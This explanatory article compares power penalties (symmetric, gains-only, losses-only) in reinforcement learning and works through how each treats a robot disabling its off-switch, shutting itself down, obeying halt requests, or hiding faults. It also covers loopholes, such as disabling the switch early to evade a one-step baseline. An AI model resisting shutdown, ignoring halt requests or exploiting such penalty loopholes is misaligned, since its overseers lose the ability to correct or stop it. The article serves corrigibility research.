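# Penalizing only gains in an AI system's power or any change in it, and how each affects shutdown

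## What does it mean to penalize a change in an AI system's power?

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward whenever the system's actions change how much it is able to do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Designers find it hard to write a reward that captures everything they care about, and a system that pursues a flawed one can do lasting harm before anyone corrects it. The system can also interfere with the correction, because even a harmless-looking reward tends to favor gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any task. Designers hope that penalizing changes in power will restrain such a system without requiring them to list every bad outcome in advance.

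The penalty can apply to any change in power, only to losses, or only to gains. This choice determines how much the system is penalized for disabling its off-switch and for pressing it.

### The agent and its reward

Researchers call the system an agent and usually describe its world as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The action yields a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

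For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts in a hallway, two steps from the kitchen. The state consists of the robot's position and which doors are open. Its actions are to roll one step in some direction, push a door, or do nothing for one time step (the no-op, written ∅). The task reward R is 1 point the first time the robot enters the kitchen and 0 at every other time step.

Points that come later count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point is worth 1 if the robot earns it on its first action, 0.9 on its second, and 0.81 on its third.

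The optimal value V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on. For the robot in the hallway, V is 0.9, because at best it reaches the kitchen on its second action. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state)

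Rolling toward the kitchen has a Q of 0.9. Doing nothing first has a Q of 0.81, because the point arrives one step later. Rolling the wrong way delays the point by two steps, so its Q is 0.729.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a no-op as an action with the same effect as the agent being off for that one time step. A no-op differs from permanent shutdown because the agent can act again at the next step.

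### Attainable utility as a measure of power

The robot in the hallway has collected no reward yet, but it is well placed to collect some. Attainable utility measures how well placed it is. It is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from a given state, for a given reward function, if it acted optimally from there. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (2018) compares utility to the dollars a person has now, and attainable utility to the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally.

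A single attainable utility measures one ability, but power is broader. Turner takes power to be a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. To measure power, designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions that it is not asked to pursue. For the vacuum cleaner, one function might give a point for entering the bedroom and another a point for reaching the balcony. If an action changes the robot's attainable utility for many of these functions, it has changed the robot's power.

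The argument for using a few arbitrary gauges to measure something as general as power is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that someone with two unrelated goals can achieve neither if they die, and probably becomes better at both if they get faster. Some experimental support comes from *Conservative Agency*, in which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) drew auxiliary reward functions at random for agents in gridworlds, which are tiny puzzle levels on a grid. They reasoned that if abilities were unrelated, they would have to draw an enormous number of functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough. These worlds are very small, though, and a handful of random gauges could easily miss what matters in a larger one.

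The 2018 post also contains a theorem that an agent cannot change its ability to maximize its own utility function without changing its ability to maximize some other one. As stated, the theorem gives little support for using attainable utility as a stand-in for power, because the other function could just be the original with every value halved. The case for using it therefore rests on the intuition and the experiments.

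Designers don't have to use random gauges. Turner names two special cases in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. One uses a survival reward, which is 1 as long as nobody has deactivated the agent. The other uses the agent's own task reward, so the gauge measures how well the agent could do at its task. A penalty built on that gauge is an own-reward penalty.

Every version of the penalty measures the agent's power, although people mostly worry about their own. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, raised this with Turner, saying that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a human's. He added that people can do at least as much as the robot can, as long as they can still correct and redirect it. That condition assumes some success at keeping the robot correctable.

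An agent that is shut down and stays off collects no more reward under any reward function, so all its attainable utilities are zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure* represents this by assigning zero utility to the empty record that a deactivated agent receives. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, all attainable utilities are also zero once an episode ends, including when the agent ends it by reaching its goal.

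The agent's attainable utility after shutdown is zero only if the agent stays off and the reward stops when it shuts down. If someone will switch the vacuum cleaner back on after ten steps, it can still reach the kitchen on the twelfth step, and its attainable utility is about 0.31. If the reward function kept giving reward for a clean floor after shutdown, the robot's attainable utility would remain positive, and switching off would look less like a loss of power.

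### Three ways to charge for a change

The penalty compares acting with doing nothing. For one auxiliary reward function, let

d = (attainable utility after acting) − (attainable utility after doing nothing)

A positive d is a gain in measured power and a negative d is a loss. In the notation above, d is Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅), with both Q values computed for the auxiliary reward function. The agent then optimizes a penalized reward in place of its task reward:

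penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ · f(d)

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task, and the function f determines which changes in power are penalized. There are three natural choices for f.

- Symmetric penalty: f(d) = |d|, which charges for any change, up or down.
- Gains-only penalty: f(d) = max(d, 0), which charges for increases and lets losses go free.
- Losses-only penalty: f(d) = max(−d, 0), which charges for decreases and lets gains go free.

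Suppose the bedroom is two steps from the robot vacuum, in the opposite direction from the kitchen, and the only gauge gives 1 point the first time the robot enters the bedroom. If the robot does nothing for a step, its attainable utility for the bedroom is 0.81. This falls to 0.729 if it rolls toward the kitchen, and to 0 if it pushes the bedroom door shut and the door locks. In a second case, the wind is about to slam the door and lock it. The robot's attainable utility is then 0 if it does nothing and 0.81 if it wedges the door open. The table gives the penalty for each action before it is multiplied by λ.

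| Action | d | Symmetric | Gains-only | Losses-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll toward the kitchen | −0.081 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Lock the bedroom door | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Wedge the door open before it locks | +0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

Under the symmetric and losses-only penalties, the robot is penalized a little even for a harmless trip toward the kitchen, since every step toward one room is a step away from another. The symmetric penalty is also as large for wedging the door open as for locking it, although wedging it only keeps open a route that the robot had a moment before. Each penalty depends on what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, and researchers have defined that baseline in several ways.

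With more than one gauge, the agent computes f(d) for each separately and then adds the results. If it added the changes first, a gain of 0.5 on one gauge and a loss of 0.5 on another would cancel. Applying the symmetric penalty to each gauge first gives a total penalty of 1.

Turner and colleagues also divide the total by a scale, normally the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing. Without it, the size of the penalty would depend on arbitrary units, since multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten. The scale also makes λ easier to interpret. In their levels, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The total loss then equals the scale, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their default of λ = 0.67. Above λ = 1, the agent never finishes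 the task. They suggest interpreting λ, loosely, as the designer's estimate of how far the task reward might be wrong.

The symmetric penalty is the sum of the other two:

|d| = max(d, 0) + max(−d, 0)

For any d, at most one term on the right is above zero. If d is 0.81 the terms are 0.81 and 0, and if d is −0.81 they are 0 and 0.81. So nothing obliges a designer to charge gains and losses at the same rate. One can give each its own weight:

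penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ₊ · max(d, 0) − λ₋ · max(−d, 0)

Setting the two weights equal gives the symmetric penalty. Setting λ₋ to zero gives the gains-only penalty, and setting λ₊ to zero gives the losses-only one. Other weights give penalties in between, such as one that penalizes a gain ten times as heavily as an equal loss. Choosing between a symmetric and a gains-only penalty is therefore a matter of deciding how large λ₋ should be.

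Krakovna and colleagues subtract the value of the current state from the value of the baseline, so their difference d is positive when the agent has lost something. One of their options, the truncated difference max(d, 0), therefore penalizes losses, although the same formula penalizes gains under the convention used here (the value after acting minus the value after doing nothing). The absolute difference is the same in either order.

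### Where the three forms came from

The losses-only form came first. In June 2018 Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind introduced relative reachability, a penalty on side effects such as broken vases. Earlier methods penalized the agent if it could no longer return to some reference state. Breaking one vase already makes return impossible, so under those methods breaking a hundred incurs the same penalty. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each state of the world from its current state with how easily it could have done so from the baseline, and averages the reductions. States that have become easier to reach neither add to the penalty nor offset it. This is sensible for a measure of damage, since opening up more options does no damage in itself.

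Turner proposed attainable utility preservation later the same year and made it symmetric, so that it penalizes gains as well as losses. It measures the attainability of arbitrary goals instead of the reachability of states. He argued that an agent can have a large impact either by using up resources that others then lack, which lowers attainable utilities, or by acquiring the means to achieve almost anything, which raises them. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. In 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli made the same case using the example of a factory robot. They argued that the robot must remain able to do the right task and its designers must remain able to give it that task. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid correction has lost no abilities, so its penalty would be zero if only losses counted.

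Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can impede the agent's ability to bring about desirable change more than penalizing losses alone would. They also treat the choice of f as independent of the rest of the design, and they tested relative reachability with the absolute difference and attainable utility with the truncated difference. Calling a penalty "relative reachability" or "attainable utility" therefore doesn't specify which changes it penalizes.

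In 2020 Turner switched to penalizing only gains in power. By then he measured power using the agent's own task reward, and he saw little reason to penalize an agent for becoming worse at its task.

The three forms of penalty differ most in how they treat shutdown. When rewards are never negative, attainable utility cannot fall below zero, and permanent shutdown reduces it to zero for every reward function, so no action can lose the agent more power. A vacuum cleaner that locks the bedroom door loses the ability to achieve one goal, but one that switches itself off permanently can no longer clean the bedroom, the kitchen, the balcony or anything else its designers might have thought to measure. If doing nothing would end in permanent shutdown, the baseline is zero, and everything the agent can still achieve by escaping shutdown counts as a gain. A losses-only penalty therefore penalizes self-shutdown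 most heavily and does not penalize escape. A gains-only penalty penalizes escape but not self-shutdown, and a symmetric penalty penalizes both.

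## What does each penalty charge for resisting, accepting or causing shutdown?

An agent seldom knows whether its operators will switch it off, but it can estimate the probability. The penalty for resisting or causing shutdown depends on that estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot vacuum has an attainable utility of 100 while it is running and 0 once it has stopped for good. Its operators will switch it off with probability q unless it interferes. If the robot does nothing, it stays at 100 with probability 1 − q and falls to 0 with probability q. On average, doing nothing is worth

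100 · (1 − q) + 0 · q = 100(1 − q)

If the robot disables the off-switch, it keeps running whatever the operators decide, so its attainable utility is 100. If it switches itself off, its attainable utility is 0. Measured against doing nothing, the changes are

d(disable the switch) = 100 − 100(1 − q) = 100q

d(self-shutdown) = 0 − 100(1 − q) = −100(1 − q)

When q is 0.9, doing nothing is worth 10, so disabling the switch is a gain of 90 and self-shutdown is a loss of 10. When q is 0.1, doing nothing is worth 90, so disabling the switch is a gain of 10 and self-shutdown is a loss of 90. These figures assume that the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown. A comparison over a single time step may not include it, which would remove most of the penalty for disabling the switch.

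Sometimes the operators can't reach a switch and can only ask the robot to halt. Doing nothing leaves the robot on and is worth the full 100, so obeying the request is a loss of 100.

The penalties in the table again leave out λ.

| Situation | Action | d | Symmetric | Gains-only | Losses-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown likely (q = 0.9) | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Disable the switch | +90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
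| | Switch itself off | −10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shutdown unlikely (q = 0.1) | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Disable the switch | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| | Switch itself off | −90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Operators can only ask | Ignore the request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Obey the request | −100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

All three penalties are zero when the robot accepts a shutdown that the operators carry out themselves, because the robot only has to do nothing. Its attainable utility falls to zero when they press the switch, but the robot did nothing to cause that.

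Turner and colleagues wanted an agent to have an incentive to accept shutdown but not to shut itself down. The symmetric penalty fits that aim well as long as the operators have a working switch, because it penalizes both disabling the switch and self-shutdown. The two penalties always add up to 100. If a robot expects to be switched off, the penalty is large for resisting and small for stopping early, and the reverse is true if it expects to stay on.

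The gains-only penalty meets only half of the aim, because it doesn't penalize the robot for shutting itself down. This may not matter much if the task reward is never negative. A stopped robot earns nothing, while an idle one can still earn something later if nobody presses the switch, so the robot has no reason to stop itself even without a penalty. The omission matters when the task reward makes stopping attractive. Suppose a designer takes a point from the vacuum for every time step in which the floor is dirty, and the floor never stays clean for long. Switching off ends the losses, and the gains-only penalty doesn't discourage it. Turner and colleagues mention a real case in which an agent learned to die on purpose before it reached a video game level where points were harder to score.

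### Turner's results on off-switches

In 2018 Turner proved two results about off-switches for the symmetric penalty. In that version of the method, every utility lies between 0 and 1. The designers choose a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and use its penalty as the unit of impact. They also choose a budget N, the number of these units the agent may use. The agent divides every penalty by N times the unit, so 1/(N × unit) serves as λ.

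Lemma 4 applies to an agent that, going by its task alone, prefers doing nothing to either disabling the switch or shutting itself off. This agent still prefers doing nothing after the designers add the penalty. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty and no penalty is negative, so the penalty can only make the other two actions less attractive. The same argument works for the gains-only and losses-only forms. Adding a penalty therefore won't spoil good behavior that was already there, but the lemma doesn't help with an agent that has a reason to resist.

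Theorem 3 deals with that agent. Suppose that avoiding shutdown is the best action for the agent's task, and let U be the additional utility, net of penalties, that the agent expects to achieve if nobody disables it. The agent leaves its off-switch alone whenever

U < (penalty for avoiding shutdown) / (N × unit)

If the right-hand side is above 1, the agent leaves the switch alone whatever its task, because no utility is above 1. Any plan that began with disabling the switch would then score below zero overall, and doing nothing never does. Turner thought that a cautious budget would almost always put the right-hand side far above 1, but he did not prove it, so designers still have to choose a budget that is small enough.

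The theorem also holds for a gains-only penalty when disabling the switch raises the agent's attainable utility on every gauge, because the gains-only penalty then equals the penalty on any change. Under a losses-only penalty, the right-hand side is zero, so the theorem gives no protection.

Turner illustrated the results with an agent in the leftmost of three squares. Each square has a gauge that gives 1 if the agent is in that square. The budget is 1 and the unit of impact is 0.5, so the agent doubles every penalty. It believes that a human is 95% likely to try to shut it down. Disabling the switch raises its attainable utility by 0.95 on every gauge, for a penalty of 1.9 after doubling. Shutting itself off makes a difference only in the 5% of cases where the human would have left it on, so the penalty is 0.1.

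Turner admitted that penalizing both disabling the switch and self-shutdown might look like magic. He explained that each action prevents something that would otherwise have happened. Disabling the switch prevents a shutdown the human wanted, and self-shutdown ends the agent's activity in the cases where the human would have let it continue. A gains-only penalty would keep the 1.9 penalty for disabling the switch and remove the 0.1 penalty for self-shutdown.

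He then made the agent's situation more tempting by rewarding it only for reaching the rightmost square and making it certain that the human would shut it off first. It can now earn its reward only by disabling the switch. The reward is worth at most 1 and the penalty is 1.9, so the agent does nothing and the human shuts it off. (Turner reuses the figure from the 95% case. With a certain shutdown the penalty would be 2, which helps his argument slightly.)

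### How large the charge has to be

The theorem's stronger condition can fail when shutdown is unlikely. In another of Turner's examples, the agent at first estimates a 0.1% chance of shutdown, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002, but the agent still leaves the switch alone. When it later sees the human get the switch ready, its estimate rises to near certainty and the penalty rises to about 1.9.

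A penalty of 0.002 is enough at the start because the agent also has very little to gain. In the example of the vacuum, suppose the robot will collect a task reward of W if it keeps running and nothing if it stops. Disabling the switch raises its expected reward from (1 − q)W to W, which is a gain of qW. Under a symmetric or gains-only penalty this costs it λ · 100q. Both amounts are proportional to q, so q cancels, and the robot disables the switch only if

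W > 100λ

With λ = 1, a robot that can earn 50 leaves the switch alone both when shutdown is likely (disabling it would gain 45 and lose 90 to the penalty) and when it is unlikely (it would gain 5 and lose 10). A robot that can earn 200 disables the switch in both cases. The choice depends on how much the robot can earn compared with λ, so a low probability of shutdown doesn't create a loophole by itself.

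However, the way designers scale the penalty can create one. They usually divide it by the attainable utility after doing nothing, which is 100(1 − q) here. If that figure covers the same time horizon as the comparison, the penalty for disabling the switch becomes λ · q/(1 − q). Suppose λ is 0.67, the default of Turner and colleagues, and the task is worth 1 point. When q is 0.9, disabling the switch would gain the robot 0.9 points but lose it 6.03 to the penalty, so it leaves the switch alone. When q is 0.1, it would gain 0.1 and lose only 0.074, so it disables the switch. With these numbers, the robot disables the switch whenever it estimates the chance of shutdown at below 33%. It would do best to act early, before the operators have any particular reason to stop it.

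Turner and colleagues also let designers scale by the penalty for some mild action instead, much as the 2018 version does with its paperclip. If the mild action's penalty does not depend on q, the cancellation above still holds and the loophole closes.

Turner pointed out that Theorem 3 covers anything that might disable the agent, and he counted this in its favor because it weakens the agent's drive to protect itself in general. But it also means that the agent is penalized for avoiding ordinary accidents. Suppose the vacuum is sliding toward a staircase and has a 90% chance of falling and breaking. Braking raises its attainable utility from 10 to 100, so the symmetric and gains-only penalties are both 90, the same as for disabling an off-switch that the operators were 90% likely to press. A reader of the 2018 post made a similar point about a test level in which the agent has to leave its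 off-switch alone. The switch could stand for a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or for an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. To tell which, the agent would need to know where the obstacle came from, and neither its attainable utility nor the level contains that information.

### When the operators can only ask

So far the agent could accept shutdown by doing nothing, but sometimes shutdown needs its help. Suppose a robot vacuum is under a sofa, out of reach, and its owner tells it to power down. If it ignores the request and does nothing, it stays on with an attainable utility of 100, and none of the three penalties applies a charge. If it carries on cleaning, it incurs only the usual small charges for moving around. If it obeys, its attainable utility drops to 0, and the symmetric and losses-only penalties each charge 100. The symmetric penalty charges the same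 amount for disabling a switch that the operators were certain to press.

The gains-only penalty is zero when the robot obeys a shutdown request, which is a clear advantage, but the robot still has no reason to obey. If finishing the floor is worth 50 points, the robot gets 50 for ignoring the request and 0 for obeying it, so it keeps cleaning. Under the symmetric penalty with λ = 1, it gets 50 for ignoring the request and −100 for obeying. Switching to the gains-only penalty reduces its preference for ignoring the owner from 150 points to 50, and the remaining 50 come from the task reward.

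Weighting gains and losses differently can't fix this, because the penalty depends only on d. If the owner cannot enforce a shutdown request, d is −100 whether the robot stops because the owner asked or for no reason. A weight on losses high enough to discourage unprompted self-shutdown therefore discourages obedience just as much, and a weight of zero penalizes neither.

The owner can change d by having a way to enforce the request. Suppose the owner is 95% likely to pull the robot out and switch it off by hand if it doesn't respond. Doing nothing is then worth only 5, so the symmetric penalty for obeying is also only 5. Blocking the owner's hand would be a gain of 95, and both the symmetric and gains-only penalties would apply to it. Enforcement makes the robot more likely to end up off, but only because the owner no longer depends on its cooperation.

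Designers could also add a bonus for obeying, which, with the numbers above, would have to exceed 50 points under the gains-only penalty and 150 under the symmetric one. A bonus that large would give the robot more points for stopping than for cleaning, and so a reason to get its owner to ask it to stop. Researchers generally want to prevent that kind of manipulation as well as resistance. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a corrigible AI as one that people can shut off without resistance, and that neither presses the switch itself nor tries to persuade anyone else to press it.

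The same description requires a corrigible AI to repair its off-switch if it breaks. Suppose the vacuum's switch has failed, and its operators would be 90% likely to use it if it worked. Doing nothing leaves the robot at 100, and repairing the switch brings it down to 10. The symmetric penalty for restoring the operators' control is therefore 90. The gains-only penalty for the repair is zero, but so is the penalty for leaving the switch broken, and the task reward favors leaving it broken.

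A designer who wants the robot to obey requests or maintain its switch has to give it a separate reason to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this by splitting the agent's objective into five parts: deference to people, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness, an extension of attainable utility preservation, and the task reward. The weights are so far apart that a lower-priority part can never outweigh a higher-priority one. In a design like this, obedience doesn't depend on how the power penalty treats losses.

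### Actions that change the odds of shutdown

Most actions that affect shutdown are less drastic than disabling a switch and only change how likely the operators are to use it. Suppose the operators are 10% likely to switch the robot vacuum off, and it honestly reports a faulty sensor, which raises the chance to 60%. Its attainable utility falls from 90 to 40. The symmetric penalty charges 50 for the report, and the gains-only penalty charges nothing. If the robot instead argues against a likely shutdown and lowers the chance from 90% to 40%, its attainable utility rises from 10 to 60, and both penalties charge 50.

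In 2018 Turner thought it was useful to penalize an agent for making its shutdown more likely. If people commit to leaving the agent on unless it behaves badly, the symmetric penalty gives it a reason to avoid anything they would disapprove of. He added that such an agent would do something bad on a small scale only if it was practically sure nobody would find out. This is less reassuring than the rest of his argument, because bad behavior raises the chance of shutdown, and so incurs this penalty, only if the operators will notice it.

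A commenter on the post worried that the penalty would also stop the agent from doing anything useful. If almost any action made people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, almost every action would incur a penalty, and under a strict limit on penalties the agent could end up doing nothing.

The gains-only penalty avoids this paralysis because it does not penalize making shutdown more likely. It also lacks the extra incentive to win people's approval that Turner hoped for. The robot still loses its chance to finish the task if someone switches it off, so it has some reason to behave acceptably and some reason to hide a faulty sensor, but both reasons are weaker than under the symmetric penalty.

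### Does the symmetric penalty make an agent averse to shutdown?

In 2020 a commenter on Turner's informal explanation of the symmetric penalty thought that an agent under this penalty would not want to be shut off, because its power would drop sharply, and to zero if nobody was going to turn it on again. They noted that this conflicts with utility indifference, an approach in which designers adjust the agent's utility so that it has no preference about whether someone presses the off-switch. They wrote that this might be fine but felt dangerous, and they wanted some assurance that the penalty would always keep the agent from gaining enough power to resist shutdown.

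Turner replied that this was much less of a problem if the penalty applied only when an action left the agent with more power than doing nothing would. In 2018, a reader had asked him whether the method would penalize an agent more for seizing control or for letting humans put it in a box. Turner said it would penalize seizing control more if the agent was going to end up in the box by default.

When the operators have a switch that works without the robot's help, the table supports Turner. The robot receives no penalty for letting them press it, but a penalty of 90 for disabling it when they are 90% likely to use it. The symmetric penalty therefore gives the robot a reason not to resist. Comparing with inaction is enough to produce this result, and penalizing only gains doesn't improve on it.

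The commenter's objection holds for actions by which the robot causes its own shutdown. The symmetric penalty is 10 or 90 for self-shutdown, 100 for obeying a request to halt, 50 for reporting a fault that worries the operators, and 90 for repairing a broken switch. Comparing with inaction doesn't help, because the robot keeps running if it does nothing. Removing the penalty for losses of power reduces all of these penalties to zero.

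Even then the robot isn't indifferent to shutdown, because its task reward still gives it a reason to stay on. In the example of the owner's request, that reason was worth 50 points. None of the three penalties can cancel it, but utility indifference aims to.

Turner's reply also doesn't give the commenter the assurance they asked for. Under either the symmetric or the gains-only penalty, the robot still disables its switch if the task is worth enough relative to λ. Because the penalty applies only to changes in power, it doesn't penalize power the robot already has. A vacuum that is already out of its owner's reach can resist shutdown without gaining any power.

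## Why does the definition of doing nothing decide the result?

Every penalty calculated so far compares an action with doing nothing. Designers still have to decide when the agent starts doing nothing in that comparison, and for how long. If the comparison includes the shutdown, the agent can accept it without penalty and is penalized for escaping. If the shutdown is left out, the agent can sometimes escape without penalty, and accepting shutdown can bring a large one.

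### Three baselines

With the starting-state baseline, the agent compares its attainable utility now with what it had when the episode began. A robot vacuum that started in working order had 100, so it is always compared with 100. When its operators switch it off, its attainable utility falls to 0, which counts as a loss of 100 even if the robot only stood still. If it disables the switch, its attainable utility stays at 100, and none of the three penalties applies. A gains-only penalty therefore no longer penalizes the robot for accepting shutdown, but it still doesn't penalize disabling the switch.

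The starting-state baseline also causes problems that don't involve off-switches. Krakovna and colleagues built a small level in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would change the starting state. The agent would try to prevent an operator from reaching the off-switch for the same reason.

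Comparing with the current state has a similar problem. Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) reviews the options. In the comments, Turner said he kept coming back to this variant, but he thought it gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a big loss.

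With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with the one it would be in if it had done nothing since the episode began. Suppose the operators planned from the outset to switch the vacuum off at noon. A vacuum that had never moved would be off by then, with an attainable utility of 0, so the real one can stand still and accept shutdown without penalty. If it escapes, its attainable utility is 100 above the baseline, and both the symmetric and gains-only penalties penalize it for this at every later step.

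Repeated charges can backfire. In another conveyor-belt level, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. Afterwards the vase is intact when it would otherwise be in pieces, so the agent keeps paying until it puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting. (For a vacuum that has escaped a planned shutdown, offsetting would be welcome, because it could end the charges by switching itself off after all.)

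Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the situation its earlier actions have created. It is penalized for each effect only once, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. The worked examples about the vacuum's off-switch used this baseline, which includes an expected shutdown only if the agent looks far enough ahead.

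The table shows the changes for a vacuum whose operators planned from the start to switch it off and are certain to do so.

| Baseline | Attainable utility in the baseline | d for accepting shutdown | d for escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Stepwise inaction, looking past the shutdown | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Stepwise inaction, looking one step ahead | about 100 | 0 | about 0 |

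### Why one step of waiting costs almost nothing

Turner and colleagues explain the last row with an example. An agent has two time steps in which it can disable its off-switch. If it does so at either step, it runs forever. Otherwise, it shuts down after the second step. The only auxiliary reward function gives it 1 point for every step it is running.

If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its attainable utility is

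1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second. Attainable utility assumes that the agent acts optimally from then on, and the optimal action for a survival reward is to disable the switch. The agent is also running while it waits, so it collects a point for that step too:

1 + γ · 1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ)

The two values are equal. The agent gains nothing by disabling the switch now instead of one step later, so d and all three penalties are 0.

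Turner and colleagues give the value of waiting as γ/(1 − γ), which leaves a gap of 1. Turner repeats the figure in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The figure would be correct if the agent earned nothing during the step it waited, but their reward function gives 1 in every state except shutdown. Correcting it slightly strengthens their point that the penalty is far too small.

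In their experiments γ is 0.996, so a running agent is worth 250 on this measure. By their figures, waiting is worth 249, so disabling the switch is a gain of 1. They divide that gain by 249 and multiply it by their default λ of 0.67, which makes the penalty about 0.003 points in levels where reaching the goal earns 1 point. By the corrected figures, the penalty is exactly zero. If they had compared disabling the switch with shutdown instead of waiting, the gain would have been 250.

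The penalty is very different one step later. If the agent does nothing at the second step, it earns 1 more point and shuts down, so disabling the switch is now a gain of 249. The scale has also dropped to 1, which brings the penalty to about 167 points. An agent that foresees the shutdown can avoid this penalty by disabling the switch at the first step. Turner and colleagues tested an agent with a one-step comparison in the survival gridworld, and it disabled its switch for this reason.

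Other gauges give nearly the same result. If a gauge gives one point for reaching a distant square, a step of delay lowers its value by 0.4%. Switching between penalizing only gains in power and penalizing any change doesn't help either, because there is hardly any change to penalize.

Turner explains the problem less formally in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a 2020 post about the gridworld results. Doing nothing usually means staying idle, but in the one-step comparison the agent waits only a moment and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which very often involves disabling the switch. The comparison is then between disabling the switch now and disabling it a moment later.

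### Looking further ahead

Having the agent stay idle for longer in the comparison fixes the problem. An inaction rollout predicts what happens over several steps if the agent does nothing. Turner suggests comparing the agent's attainable utility after it disables the switch and waits four steps with its attainable utility after it waits five steps. In the two-step example, the agent that disabled the switch is still running at the end and has an attainable utility of 250. The agent that only waited has shut down and has an attainable utility of 0. Disabling the switch now counts as a gain of 250, and accepting shutdown still incurs no penalty.

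The planning agents in the gridworlds used rollouts that ran to the ninth time step. Turner and colleagues found that the exact length didn't affect the results, as long as the rollout included the relevant events. In their level the shutdown comes after two steps, so even a short rollout includes it. But if operators plan to switch a robot off in an hour and its rollout covers nine seconds, both branches end with the robot still running, and disabling the switch incurs no penalty. The same loophole as before remains whenever a robot can foresee a shutdown that lies beyond the end of its rollout.

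Krakovna and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by comparing the two rollouts at every later step. They take a weighted average of the attainable utilities along each rollout, and each successive step counts for a little less because of the discount factor. On the survival gauge with γ = 0.996, this gives

gain from disabling the switch = 250 · γⁿ

where n is the number of steps after the current one at which the idle agent could still disable the switch. In the two-step example n is 1, and the gain is 249. If the agent has 200 more chances, the gain is about 112, and with 1,000 more it is about 4.5. A nine-step rollout gives 0 in both of those cases. The averaged version still favors disabling the switch early, but the discount for acting early grows gradually.

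Either kind of rollout requires a model of the environment, and an agent that learns purely by trial and error doesn't have one. Vika notes that a partial model is enough, since it only has to predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

### When the agent provokes its own shutdown

An agent can also make its own shutdown more likely, as the vacuum did when it reported a faulty sensor. Suppose nobody plans to switch the vacuum off, but it smashes through a glass door on its way to the kitchen, which makes its operators 90% likely to switch it off a few steps later.

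With the stepwise baseline and a long enough rollout, smashing the door counts as a loss of 90. At the next step, the baseline already includes the likely shutdown, so the robot can accept it without penalty, while disabling the switch counts as a gain of 90. The table shows the total penalties, leaving out λ, discounting and any damage to the robot's other abilities.

| What the robot does | Symmetric | Gains-only | Losses-only |
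|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smashes it, then accepts shutdown | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Smashes it, then disables the switch | 180 | 90 | 90 |

Under the losses-only penalty, a robot that has smashed the door receives no further penalty for disabling the switch. With a one-step comparison, the provocation of smashing the door would count as almost no loss, because the robot could still disable the switch afterwards.

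The ordinary inaction baseline gives a worse result. If the robot had never moved, it would not have smashed anything, so its operators would have left it on and its attainable utility would still be 100. The real robot faces a likely shutdown, which puts it 90 below that. The symmetric and losses-only penalties apply to this gap at every step until the robot either shuts down or offsets the loss by disabling the switch, which returns its attainable utility to 100. A gains-only penalty is zero in either case, because the robot never rises above the baseline. The inaction baseline therefore works when operators planned the shutdown in advance, but it fails when they want to stop an agent because of what it has done, which is probably when they need the off-switch most.

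The stepwise baseline handles this case better because it treats whatever is already under way as normal, but that can be a serious flaw in other cases. Vika gives the example of a car that is rewarded for reaching the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing carries it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the car can run the light without further penalty and would probably be penalized for stopping. Hitting the pedestrian then carries no further penalty for the same reason that accepting a provoked shutdown carries none.

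Vika would rather return to the inaction baseline, which gives the car a reason to brake. To stop the agent from undoing its own task, she proposes rewarding it in every state where the task is still complete. The vase agent would keep earning points as long as the vase was intact.

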